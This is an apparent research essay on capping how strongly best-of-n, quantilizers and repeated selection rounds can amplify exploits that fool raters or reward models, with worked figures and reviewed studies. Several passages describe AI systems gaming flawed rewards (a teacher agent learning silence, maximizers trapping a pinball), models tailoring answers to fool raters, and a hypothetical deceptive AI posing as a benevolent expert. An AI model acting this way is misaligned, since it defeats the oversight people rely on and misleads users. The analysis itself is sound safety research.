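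Many systems combine both kinds of selection. Suppose a reward model picks the best candidate from each of four groups of sixteen, and a person then picks one of the four finalists. The winner comes from 64 candidates, so an exploit that fools both the reward model and the person can become almost 64 times as common. This can happen even though the person makes only a two-bit choice and a report might honestly call the procedure "best of four, chosen by people".

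The same problem arises in statistics when analysts reuse a data set. In the setting that Russo and Zou study, an analyst asks a series of questions about one fixed data set, choosing each question in light of earlier answers. Without any safeguard, the error can grow with the square root of the number of questions. With a suitable amount of random noise added to each answer, it grows only with the fourth root, so 10,000 questions multiply the error by about 10 instead of 100. These rates are for normally distributed data and will not transfer exactly to a reward model. They do apply fairly directly to an operator who keeps adjusting a model's instructions against one stored set of human ratings. Each adjustment can fit the same random errors, which would change if the operator collected fresh ratings.

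### Could costly approval supply 33 bits?

A discussion on the forum LessWrong shows how much depends on whether the bits come from people or from a model of them. It took place under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post by Raemon about asking an AI system for a plan to do something very hard, such as curing cancer. Raemon argues that checking the plans would not be enough for safety, because acceptable plans are so rare that a careful reader would have to go through a vast number of bad ones first.

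One commenter, the optimist in what follows, doubted that the rarity of good plans was a serious obstacle. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of selection if one in a hundred is good, and about 33 bits if one in ten billion is. The optimist saw no clear qualitative difference between the two, and proposed training a neural network to imitate people's judgments and then optimizing plans against it.

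A skeptic replied that each judgment might take ten hours of thought, so if one plan in 100 million were good, reviewers would need about 100,000 years to find one they approved of. That estimate is too low, because 33 bits corresponds to one plan in ten billion, which would take about 11 million years. The skeptic also doubted that a bad planner is bad by chance. A Go program that loses 99.999% of its games against an expert system is only a few bits short of winning by this kind of count, but nobody can turn it into a strong player just by filtering its games.

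The optimist answered that reviewers did not have to wait for a success. People had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by choosing which of two attempts looked more like one, long before any attempt succeeded. Reviewers could also mark which part of a plan was unacceptable, and a capable system might predict their verdicts from a general understanding of people. The skeptic agreed that comparisons would help but still did not expect reviewers to provide 33 bits in any reasonable time if each judgment took ten hours. By then the optimist had conceded that 33 bits was much too low and estimated, with 50% confidence, that between 1,000 and 100,000 were needed.

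The number of bits in each judgment explains much of this disagreement. Rejecting a plan that was almost certain to be bad gives almost no information. If one plan in ten billion is good, an approve-or-reject judgment yields about 3.5 billionths of a bit on average, while a comparison between two well-matched plans can yield a whole bit. If each comparison ruled out half of the remaining possibilities, 33 would be enough, and they would take 330 hours. Nobody knows how to arrange plans this way, but the optimist is right that the design of the question matters enormously. On the optimist's own later estimate, at one bit per ten-hour comparison, people would need 10,000 to a million hours, or roughly 5 to 500 working years. That is expensive but possible for a large organization. The skeptic's point about Go still holds, because knowing what people want does not by itself produce a system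 that can deliver it.

Another commenter's objection matters more for exploits. Suppose reviewers mistake a harmful plan for a good one once in a million times. If there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, about 10,000 good plans pass review for each harmful one. With 10⁵⁰ harmful plans for every good one, 10⁴⁴ harmful plans pass for each good one. A reviewer who wrongly passes one bad plan in 128 can therefore supply at most seven bits of selection towards good plans, however many plans the system generates. The optimist replied that people can check twice and combine several sources of information. This works to the extent that the checks fail independently, which the objector doubted they would. Two reviewers with that error rate could supply 14 bits if their errors were independent, but only seven if they shared the same blind spot.

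Even if the optimist is right that 33 bits of selection are feasible, that selection would be for *predicted approval*. It could make an output more than eight billion times as likely as before. If that much selection is feasible, someone trying to limit exploits has reason to be concerned.

### When few bits do a lot of harm

The idea that a little information can do only a little harm comes from the same work on repeated data analysis. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews results showing that limiting the information revealed early in an analysis also limits the bias introduced later. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives guarantees for procedures whose output fits in a short string. The intuition is that a result that fits in b bits can take at most 2^b values. If each possible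 value, fixed in advance, would be misleading with probability p, then the value chosen using the data is misleading with probability at most p times 2^b.

For best-of-n, this is the familiar bound of np, which protects only when p is small. The next table shows how many candidates it takes for an exploit to win at least half the time, assuming raters always prefer it.

| How often the reference model produces the exploit | Candidates needed | Bits in one pick among them |
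|---|---|---|
| 30% of outputs | 2 | 1 |
| 5% | 14 | 3.8 |
| 0.5% (the invented citation) | 139 | 7.1 |
| One in a million | 693,147 | 19.4 |

A limit of four bits (16 candidates) works very well against the one-in-a-million exploit and fails against the two most common ones. Common exploits are plausible. If half of a model's answers sound more certain than the evidence allows, and raters prefer confidence, a single choice between two answers raises the share of overconfident answers from 50% to 75%. A choice among four (two bits) raises it to 94%. The operator could not have foreseen this by calculating information, because the problem comes from the reference model's habits and the raters' taste.

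The number of bits also doesn't show what the choice is about. In an example from Russo and Zou, an analyst picks among many results by looking only at an unrelated one. The pick can carry the full log n nats of information without introducing any bias. Selection by a criterion unrelated to raters' errors is similarly harmless in this respect. An operator could draw 64 answers, discard those whose citations are not in a library catalog, pick four of the rest at random, and let a person choose among them. The person would still supply at most two bits, and the catalog check would not favor answers for fooling people, although it would favor any that exploited flaws in the catalog.

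Conversely, one bit can affect many outputs. Suppose raters compare two sets of instructions for the same model, and they prefer the set that makes the model sound certain about everything. Their single choice between two options provides only one bit, but it affects every answer the model gives from then on, perhaps millions of them. Public leaderboards, where votes decide between whole systems, also apply selection at this level. A cap on candidates per prompt doesn't cover such choices.

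## Picking at random from the best-rated fraction

An operator can also limit selection without shrinking the pool, by not always taking the top-rated candidate. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule of this kind, called a quantilizer, in 2015. She had in mind software agents that choose actions by an imperfect measure of success, such as a stock-trading program that counts its profits and ignores whether it crashes the market. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, describes the rule as a compromise between a person and a maximizer. The rule starts with what people usually do and uses the measure of success to narrow the options.

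### The rule, and a version for a finite pool

A *quantilizer* picks at random from the best-rated fraction q of the reference model's outputs, in proportion to the model's probabilities. With q = 1, it is the reference model. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches always returning the best-rated output that the reference model can produce. On the percentile scale, its density is 1/q above the cutoff at 1 − q and zero below it, so the mean percentile is 1 − q/2. Every output above the cutoff is 1/q times as likely as under the reference model.

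Nobody can list all the outputs of a language model, so in practice the operator works with a sample:

1. Sample N candidates from the reference model.
2. Have raters mark the best m of them.
3. Pick one of those m at random, with equal odds.

Picking at random from the top m of N candidates approximates a quantilizer with q = m/N, so picking from the top 4 of 40 gives q = 0.1. The approximation keeps the quantilizer's cap on upweighting, so no output becomes more than N/m times as likely. An output with probability p under the reference model appears Np times on average among N candidates, and each appearance has at most a 1/m chance of being the final pick, so the output's probability after selection is at most Np/m. As with best-of-n, this holds however badly the raters judge and even if the candidates are correlated.

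The cap depends on the operator following all three steps. If raters find only one of the 40 candidates acceptable and the operator returns it, the factor for that prompt can reach 40 instead of 10. It can also reach 40 if a user chooses a favorite among the four finalists. If a filter has already cut 400 samples down to 40, N is 400 and the cap is 100. If ten candidates tie for the top score, the operator can pick at random among all ten, which selects less strongly than picking among four.

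### What the rule guarantees

Suppose outputs can do harm that approval ratings don't reflect, and that this harm averages c per output in the reference model. Since selection makes no output more than 1/q times as likely, the average harm after selection is at most c/q, which is 10 times the reference model's harm for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The bound holds even if the operator doesn't know which outputs are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses it to choose q. Someone who will accept an average harm of r can set q to c/r. For example, if each invented citation does one unit of harm and the reference model produces an average of one per 200 outputs, c is 0.005, and a limit of 0.05 gives q = 0.1.

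Best-of-10 has the same guarantee, because it also never multiplies any probability by more than ten. But Taylor proved that the quantilizer achieves the highest average approval of all the rules that guarantee at most 1/q times the reference model's harm, whatever that harm turns out to be.

The proof considers a guarantee that must hold for every possible pattern of harm, including one where a single output causes all of it. Average harm is then proportional to that output's probability, so the rule can make the output at most 1/q times as likely. The same argument applies to every output. Under this cap, the rule gets the most approval by giving the best-rated output the highest probability allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. That happens when the best-rated fraction q is used up, and the resulting rule is the quantilizer.

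The first half of the argument also counts against some rules that look cautious. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) considers rules that add a bonus for resembling the demonstrations and then return the single output with the highest total. Such a rule always returns the same output. If the reference model produces that output once in a million samples, the rule makes it a million times as likely, and all the hidden harm could be in that output.

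### When hidden effects can also be good

So far, we have assumed that hidden effects can only be harmful. The guarantee about an output's overall value depends on this assumption, but the cap on how often exploits appear does not. If outputs can also be better than they look, the average hidden harm may be low only because equally large benefits offset large harms, and selection can keep the harms while dropping the benefits.

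Suppose that 90% of a model's answers contain a warning that does one unit of good, and that the other 10% leave it out and do nine units of harm. The average hidden effect is zero. If raters never notice the warning and slightly prefer shorter answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns only the harmful ones. The average harm rises from zero to nine units, although no answer has become more than ten times as likely.

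Carey extended Taylor's guarantee to cover this case. If no output's hidden benefit exceeds b, the average net harm after selection is at most

c/q + b·(1−q)/q

where c is now the reference model's net hidden harm. For q = 0.1 the bound is 10c + 9b, and the example with the warnings reaches it exactly. The quantilizer still has the best guarantee of any rule as long as hidden benefits have a limit, but each unit of that limit costs nine units of guaranteed value. The theorems are therefore useful mainly when outputs can be much worse than raters think but only slightly better.

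Carey also worked out what happens when the assumption fails. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, an adversary can assign the maximum harm to every output in the top fraction and balance it with benefits elsewhere. Either the top-rated output or the unselected reference model then has a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between. If neither harms nor benefits are limited, only the unselected reference model has any guarantee.

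The task determines which case applies. Question answering probably fits the assumption fairly well, because a factual answer can mislead a reader badly but is seldom far more useful than a competent rater believes. Research ideas fit it less well, because raters may undervalue the ones that turn out to matter. MIRI acknowledges the related limitation that quantilizers do poorly when even ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

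### Comparison with best-of-n

At the same cap on upweighting, the quantilizer gets more approval than best-of-n. With a cap of ten, the ideal quantilizer reaches a mean percentile of 0.95 and best-of-10 reaches 0.91. Best-of-10 multiplies probability by the full factor of ten only at the very top of the scale, and by less everywhere else.

At the same KL divergence, best-of-n gets more approval than a quantilizer. A quantilizer's density is constant above the cutoff, so its KL divergence is log(1/q), or 2.30 nats for q = 0.1, compared with 1.40 for best-of-10. A quantilizer limited to 1.40 nats needs q = 0.25 and reaches a mean percentile of only 0.88, compared with 0.9091 for best-of-10. No rule could do much better than best-of-10 here, since the highest possible mean percentile at 1.40 nats is about 0.9095.

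For an operator worried about rare and serious exploits, the upweighting factor matters because it directly limits how often they appear. An operator more concerned about general drift in the outputs, such as a loss of variety or a gradual change in style, has more reason to compare the methods at equal KL. Even at an equal KL of 1.40 nats, the quantilizer caps upweighting at about 4, while best-of-10 allows 10.

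To match a quantilizer's mean percentile, best-of-n needs n = 2/q − 1, which makes its cap on the factor nearly twice as high. For q = 0.1, the match is best-of-19, which has a 9.1% risk of an invented citation, compared with 5.0% for the quantilizer. The quantilizer's advantage is smaller when quality is measured in standard deviations. If approval tracked quality perfectly apart from the exploits and quality were normally distributed, the quantilizer would reach 1.75, about the same as best-of-16, which has a risk of 7.7%.

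This advantage applies to exploits that raters rank near the very top. An exploit that fools raters only moderately well can be more likely to be selected by a quantilizer than by best-of-n, as the next table shows. Each entry is the factor by which selection multiplies the exploit's probability.

| Percentile at which raters place the exploit | Best-of-10 | Best-of-19 | Random pick from the top 4 of 40 | Ideal quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
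|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80th | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 92nd | 4.7 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 10 |
| 95th | 6.3 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 99th | 9.1 | 15.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| Top of the scale | 10 | 19 | 10 | 10 |

Compared with best-of-19, the ideal quantilizer is safer against exploits rated above roughly the 96th percentile but worse against those between the 90th and the 96th. Best-of-n usually passes over exploits in the lower range because it finds a better-rated output, whereas the quantilizer ignores differences in rating above its cutoff. An operator who knows that raters give most exploits good but not outstanding marks has little reason to prefer a quantilizer, though the worst-case theorem doesn't assume that the operator knows this.

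If exploits do collect at the very top, the operator could also discard the top candidate. Suppose raters rank the best five of 40 candidates, and the operator drops the first and picks at random from the other four. An invented citation that always outranks ordinary answers can then be picked only if the pool contains at least two of them. Its chance of being picked falls from 5.0% to about 0.5%, roughly the reference model's own rate, while the mean percentile falls only from 0.94 to 0.91. The improvement depends entirely on exploits outranking everything else. The guaranteed cap is still ten, and dropping the top candidate does not make an exploit that raters tend to place second or third any less likely to be picked.

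### The cost in samples and in rater time

The ideal quantilizer is defined for an unlimited pool. With a finite pool, the mean percentile is slightly lower, at 1 − (m+1)/(2(N+1)). The next table compares several rules by the number of samples they need.

| Rule | Samples | Cap on upweighting | Mean percentile | Chance that an invented citation wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 4.9% |
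| Random pick from the top 2 of 20 | 20 | 10 | 92.9% | 5.0% |
| Random pick from the top 4 of 40 | 40 | 10 | 93.9% | 5.0% |
| Random pick from the top 10 of 100 | 100 | 10 | 94.6% | 5.0% |
| Best-of-19 | 19 | 19 | 95.0% | 9.1% |
| Best-of-40 | 40 | 40 | 97.6% | 18% |

Going from best-of-10 to the top 4 of 40 quadruples the number of samples and raises the mean percentile by three points. This may be worthwhile when a reward model scores the answers and generating them takes little compute. When people have to read all 40 answers, it takes a lot of work, and picking from the top 2 of 20 already gives about half of the possible gain.

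An operator with a reliable score can reduce the computation needed by setting a threshold in advance. If 10% of the reference model's outputs for a prompt score above the threshold, the operator draws outputs one at a time and returns the first that does. This is exactly the ideal quantilizer, and it takes ten draws on average, although about one prompt in 68 will need more than 40. However, the threshold has to suit each prompt. A single threshold for all prompts might let through 10% of the answers to easy questions and only 1% of the answers to hard ones, which raises the cap on the hard ones to 100. A long run of rejected samples suggests that the threshold is too high for that prompt.

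*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, by Goldberger and Rudi (2026), studies how people can find the best few items in a large pool without spending too long on it. They can give one item a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or compare two items. Thumbs ratings take little effort and quickly separate good items from bad, but they are poor at ordering items of similar quality. Comparisons are better at this, but early on they waste effort on pairs of bad items. The proposed method therefore tends to begin with ratings and move to comparisons. At each step, it chooses the judgment expected to most reduce mistakes about which items belong in the top group, relative to the effort required.

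Goldberger and Rudi found that the method beat the few existing alternatives in simulations, including some with artificial raters who differed in accuracy and bias. They assume that each item has one underlying value that raters perceive with some noise. The method can save rater time, but a mistake that every rater makes would count as part of the value, so the method cannot detect an exploit that fools all the raters.

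Finding the exact top group also matters less here than in hiring or awarding prizes. If raters mark the fifth-best candidate instead of the fourth, the outcome's approval drops slightly, but the cap stays at N/m. The random pick also discards most of the information in the raters' marks. Marking 4 of 40 candidates can carry up to 16.5 bits, but the final output carries at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of information about the ratings.

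### Carey's three control tasks

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of the forum's posts on the subject, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic for choosing among rated answers, which takes only a few lines of code. The description is fairer for agents that act over many steps, because their outputs are whole strategies, which few people know how to sample and rank.

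Carey tested the idea on three simulated control tasks in which the score given to the system differed from the goal. Recordings of people attempting the tasks served as the reference distribution. For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by the flawed score and trained a neural network to imitate the top-scoring fraction q. Carey compared these quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recordings and a reinforcement-learning system that maximized the flawed score.

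| Task | Recorded attempts | Flawed score | Actual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward at the ankle | Stay upright and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

The methods section gives q as 0.125 to 0.5, but the results cover 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, each with five training runs. The maximizers exploited the flawed score in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward until it fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers came closer to the actual goal than the maximizers did in every task.

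The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation than against the maximizers. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than imitation, and those with larger q were barely better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract says that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks, but it outperformed imitation only in Hopper.

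The pattern also doesn't match the theory. The quantilizers did best in Hopper, but the guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, the one task that satisfied the assumption that hidden effects can't be good. One likely reason is that the best 1% of recordings contained about 38 attempts in Hopper but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which is very little data for training a network. Carey warns that the trained systems only approximate true quantilizers. An operator who picks from sampled answers avoids this problem because picking requires no training, but anyone who fine-tunes a model on the selected answers faces it again.

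The experiments support the claim that quantilizing is safer than maximizing a badly flawed score. They provide little evidence that quantilizing is better than no selection. The flawed scores were also much cruder than most raters' judgment.

### A guarantee when a few rewards are false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), assumes a limit on how many states have false rewards, rather than a limit on the average harm. Each state the agent can be in has a reward between 0 and 1, and in a few states the agent observes the wrong reward. The quantilizing agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there.

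The researchers also assume that good states are common: at most half of the states have a true reward below 0.5, at most 90% have one below 0.9, and so on. If at most 0.1% of states are false, the best threshold is 0.968. At least about 3.2% of all states meet it, so even if every false state does, the chance of picking one is at most about 1 in 32. The agent's average true reward is then at least 0.94, within about 0.06 of the maximum. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can get almost no true reward, because a false state may have the highest observed reward.

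Everitt and colleagues tried this in a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four others had a true reward of 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement-learning method that mostly takes the action with the highest estimated reward. The soft-max version chooses actions at random, favoring those with higher estimates.

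| Method | One good tile | Two good tiles | Four good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Soft-max Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizing agents did much better on average, and improved greatly with more good tiles. But the results varied widely between runs, because an agent that settles on the false tile stays there. With one good tile, the recommended threshold of 0.8 gave only 0.05, far below the 0.45 that an even choice between the good tile and the false one would give. The theory behind that threshold assumes that good states are common, which was far from true in that grid.

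The poor soft-max results show that randomness alone is not enough. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same false state. A rule that randomizes over actions will nearly always reach the false state, but a rule that randomizes over states will reach it only half the time. A quantilizer that sampled actions uniformly would fail in the same way as soft-max. For text, a random pick therefore protects against an exploit only if the exploit is rare in the distribution that supplies the candidates. If four finalists all repeat the same convincing error in different words, picking among them at random will not avoid it.

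### Objections to the rule

Demski and Garrabrant object that operators will be tempted to keep lowering q, because performance seems to improve while the risk rises unnoticed, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. They also ask where a trustworthy reference distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its average harm or decide how much harm is acceptable.

These criticisms are fair, but most of them apply equally to n. The quantilizer's tradeoff is at least easy to state. Halving q doubles the cap on harm and raises the mean percentile by q/4. Going from 0.1 to 0.05 gains 2.5 percentile points, while going from 0.01 to 0.005 gains only a quarter of a point. An operator who judges by percentile therefore has less and less reason to keep lowering q. These shrinking gains offer little protection if the operator judges by a score on which rare outputs look far better than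 the rest, because lowering q then keeps producing visible improvements.

Demski and Garrabrant's other objection is about systems that build other systems. A quantilizer has no reason to make its successors quantilize, and building a maximizer may be a very effective way to score well. MIRI answers that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if handing over to a maximizer is very unlikely under the reference distribution. Under the cap, if the reference model proposes such a step with probability p, a quantilizer takes it with probability at most p/q.

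This reply to the objection works as long as p is small. That may have been true of the human actions Taylor had in mind, but it is probably not true of a coding model. Programmers who need good settings for a program often write a loop that tries many and keeps the best, and a model trained on their work will propose the same. The cap then offers little protection. The objection hardly applies to answers that people only read.

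A more technical objection is that a quantilizer is nearly equivalent to a maximizer that can transmit only log₂(1/q) bits. In a fixed, numbered list of strategies drawn at random, one from the best fraction q will usually appear within the first few multiples of 1/q entries. A maximizer that can transmit slightly more than log₂(1/q) bits can therefore transmit that strategy's number and score at least as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the reference distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, any strategy that b bits can describe makes up at least roughly 2⁻ᵇ of the distribution, so a quantilizer with q near 2⁻ᵇ will score about as well as a maximizer restricted to b bits. Critics conclude that quantilizing adds nothing beyond restricting an AI system's output, which safety researchers already considered an inadequate safeguard.

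The first half of this argument is correct. A maximizer that picks the best of 1/q randomly drawn entries is best-of-n with n = 1/q. For q = 0.1, it is close to picking at random from the best-rated tenth, since both rules have a cap of ten and their mean percentiles are 0.91 and 0.95.

The second half depends on a reference distribution in which anything with a short description is reasonably common. A model that imitates people doesn't have that property. A command that deletes a company's database takes only a few words, but a well-behaved model might produce it less than once in a billion samples. A maximizer that could send any short message could choose that command every time, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it at most ten times in a billion. The two can achieve similar scores and still differ enormously in the harm they do. The quantilizer protects the operator because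 harmful outputs are rare in the reference model and quantilizing makes them at most 1/q times as likely.

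## The source of the candidates and repeated rounds of selection

A limit on selection caps how many times more common an exploit can become, so its frequency after selection also depends on how common it was in the reference model. If one output in five has a trait that always wins approval, best-of-4 selects an output with that trait 59% of the time. The figure for the invented citation is 2%, although the cap on upweighting is four in both cases. A quantilizer with the same cap does even worse against the more common trait. It samples from the best-rated quarter of outputs, four-fifths of which have the trait, so it returns one of them 80% of the time.

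Selection can amplify an unwanted trait even when raters make no mistakes. If a model's most thorough answers also flatter the reader, raters who correctly choose thoroughness will select flattery too. Suppose a fifth of answers have such a trait and score one standard deviation higher on average than the rest. With normally distributed scores, the trait appears in about 37% of winners at n = 4 and 56% at n = 16. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports a similar rise in a controlled experiment, where a bias tied to quality went from 20% of selected answers at n = 1 to 60% at n = 16. The paper leaves open whether this happens in ordinary training. More careful raters would not help unless the trait is a fault by the standard they apply.

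### Repeated rounds multiply

If developers train a model to imitate best-of-n winners and then pick the best of n outputs from the new model by the same standard, the result can be equivalent to best-of-n² from the original model. On the original model's percentile scale, the best of n candidates lies at or below u with probability uⁿ. A perfect imitator's outputs follow the same distribution, so the best of n of those lies at or below u with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, as it would under best-of-n². After k rounds, the result is best-of-nᵏ. Five rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to best-of-1,024, although each selection is among only four candidates.

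| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single selection | KL divergence from the original model, in nats | Sum of each round's own KL divergence | Chance of an invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2.0% |
| 2 | Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.27 | 7.7% |
| 3 | Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 1.91 | 27% |
| 4 | Best-of-256 | 4.55 | 2.55 | 72% |
| 5 | Best-of-1,024 | 5.93 | 3.18 | 99.4% |

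Adding up the KL divergences of the separate rounds underestimates the total. Each round's divergence is an average over that round's winners, but the total is an average over the final winners, which come mostly from the part of the scale that every earlier round favored. An operator who measures each round against the model that round started from will get 0.64 nats five times, and each result will look harmless.

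Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, use this compounding deliberately. Imitating best-of-n directly takes too many samples when n is large, so they imitate best-of-2 and periodically replace the candidate-generating model with the newly trained one. If the imitation were perfect, ten replacements would amount to best-of-1,024 and twenty to about best-of-1,000,000. A reviewer of such a system would learn very little from the setting n = 2 without also knowing how many times the developers replaced the model.

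In practice, a model imitates the winners imperfectly. Sessa and colleagues explain that some training objectives make its outputs more spread out than the winners, while others can make it collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs. Collapse could raise the probability of one output by much more than a factor of n, so the nᵏ bound is guaranteed only if the imitation is perfect in every round.

The rating standard can also change between rounds. With perfect imitation, k rounds can make an output at most nᵏ times as likely, whoever rates it, but an exploit comes close to that limit only if it fools the raters in every round. An exploit that fools only the first group gains its factor of four once, and later raters may well make it less likely again.

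Compounding can happen without anyone planning it. Popular image generators show users four pictures for each request, and the ones users enlarge end up in public datasets that developers can train on. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this loop as soft best-of-n, in which the user picks at random but is more likely to pick pictures with higher approval scores. Each round multiplies an output's probability by less than the number of pictures shown. But if every new model trains only on the chosen pictures, the loop still converges on the highest-scoring outputs the original model could produce, and variety disappears. The average score rises fastest while outputs still differ a lot in score, so the early rounds probably change the model the most.

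### Blocks of text and steps of a task

Selection also compounds within a single answer if the system chooses block by block. The KL bound that Beirami and colleagues prove grows with the number of blocks, so longer answers can get more selection under the same settings. With four candidates per block and blocks of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the bound is 2.5 nats for a 100-token answer, which has 4 blocks, and 12 nats for a 600-token answer, which has 19.

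How much block-by-block selection favors an exploit depends on whether the exploit fits in one block. Suppose an answer has ten blocks and an invented citation is equally likely in any of them. Choosing the best of four for every block raises its overall frequency from 0.5% to 2.0%, the same as choosing among four whole answers. Now suppose each block independently has a 50% chance of slanting the evidence in one direction, and raters always prefer the slanted version. The reference model slants all ten blocks in about 0.1% of answers. Choosing among four whole answers could raise that to at most 0.4%, but choosing block by block raises it to 52%. Block-by-block selection is therefore most dangerous for faults that build up gradually, such as a one-sided argument, which are also hard to see when a rater judges one passage at a time.

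The same arithmetic applies to systems that act in steps. A trading program might pick each day from the best-rated tenth of the actions its reference model proposes. If each day's trade does harm separately from the others, the harms add up, and the total stays within ten times the reference model's total. But a ruinous position might take five days of buying the same stock. If the reference model buys that stock on one day in ten, independently, it builds the position once in 100,000 attempts. If buying is also the best-rated tenth of actions each day, the program builds the position every time, so the bound on harm grows from 10 to 10⁵ times the reference model's.

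An operator can avoid this by sampling and rating whole plans, which keeps the cap at ten for the entire episode. To keep that cap while choosing every day, the operator would need a daily factor of at most 1.58, which means picking at random from the best-rated 63% of actions. Step-by-step selection can also lead the system into situations that the reference model would rarely have reached by itself, where an estimate of the model's average harm in ordinary situations might not hold.

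### Selection that has already happened inside the model

These calculations count only the selection that an operator applies to the candidates, not any selection that went into producing them. This is the main objection to relying on a limit. Most modern chat models have had reinforcement learning for approval before anyone samples from them. Suppose such training has raised the rate of invented citations from 0.5% to 10%. Best-of-4 then returns one 34% of the time. The operator can truthfully report a cap of four, even though invented citations are 69 times as common as before the approval training.

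The problem is worse if the model plans its answers around the raters. A model that reasons at length before answering could write ten drafts and submit the one it predicts raters will like best. If its predictions are accurate, choosing among four of its answers amounts to choosing among 40 drafts. If the model can construct an exploit whenever one would win, every candidate will contain one, and even n = 1 gives no protection. The cap still holds, but it is useless to the operator because the probability it multiplies is already close to one.

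A model that imitates trustworthy people might be a safer source of candidates, but Cohen and colleagues show why staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people. Suppose careful experts never invent citations, and a model trained on their answers does so 1% of the time. The KL divergence measured from the experts to the model is only 0.01 nats, because the model gives the experts' answers almost as much probability as the experts do. A system identical to the model has zero divergence from it, but the divergence measured from the system to the experts is infinite, because the system sometimes invents citations and the experts never do. Imitation training keeps the divergence from the experts to the model small but does little to limit the divergence in the other direction.

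Their theorem about reward-seeking after a novel event concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of how people behave and gives more weight to shorter ones. Every explanation has a variant that predicts the same behavior until some unprecedented event and pure reward-seeking afterwards. The imitator's data can't rule out the variant, because the event has never happened. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the variant has about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent with a KL budget of 14 nats could seek reward every time after the event, whereas best-of-16 could raise the probability of that behavior to at most 16 in a million, as long as there is no selection beyond choosing among those 16 candidates.

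Cohen and colleagues also tried a practical version with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and they trained an agent, initialized from the same model, to play the teacher. A second program rewarded the agent when the student's replies sounded positive. They allowed the agent a total KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. The agent learned to say nothing. The student tended to respond to silence with an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. Most of the allowed KL divergence went into switching to silence in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added almost none.

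An AI judge preferred the unmodified model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%. With a divergence of 10 nats, a behavior found in one conversation in 22,000 can come to appear in every conversation, and the researchers doubted that teachers who repeatedly say nothing are that common in real text. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats away from the people the imitator was imitating. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the agent was silent about as often at 10 nats and more often at 20, although the divergence per token was lower. The researchers therefore advise developers to count total divergence rather than divergence per token.

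The experiment is small, with three usable runs at each budget, and it doesn't test the theory's claim that reward-seeking strategies are simple. It also involves far more selection than most operators apply to finished answers. By the best-of-n formula, 10 nats corresponds to choosing among about 60,000 whole conversations. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reinforcement learning, and about models that have already been through it, than about best-of-4.

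### Prompting a model to act as a good person

An operator could also try to get a trustworthy source of candidates through the choice of prompt. Adam Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers prompting a model trained on human text with a statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish some task, followed by the opening of that person's plan. A single sample should then be about as safe and useful as a plan by a random person who fits that description. The plan might still be unsafe, because the prompt also fits someone who wrongly believes they are good.

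Asking a generative model for plans by an extremely capable person improves the plans but also increases the harm they could do. Taking more samples and keeping the best has a similar effect, since it favors writers who are rare in the training text. Jermyn worries that one of these rare writers could be a deceptive AI system pretending to be a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. He concludes that quantilizing adds little to a generative model, because its danger grows as much as its power, and because picking from the top fraction q takes 1/q samples to get only log₂(1/q) bits of selection.

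A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than a maximizer, not safer than the model that supplies the candidates. The commenter also thought the tradeoff between filtering and safety mattered less than the possibility that the training distribution was already unsafe. This seems right for small n. If one plan in a million comes from a deceptive character, best-of-10 makes such plans at most ten times as common, which is a minor concern next to a flaw that affects 5% of ordinary plans.

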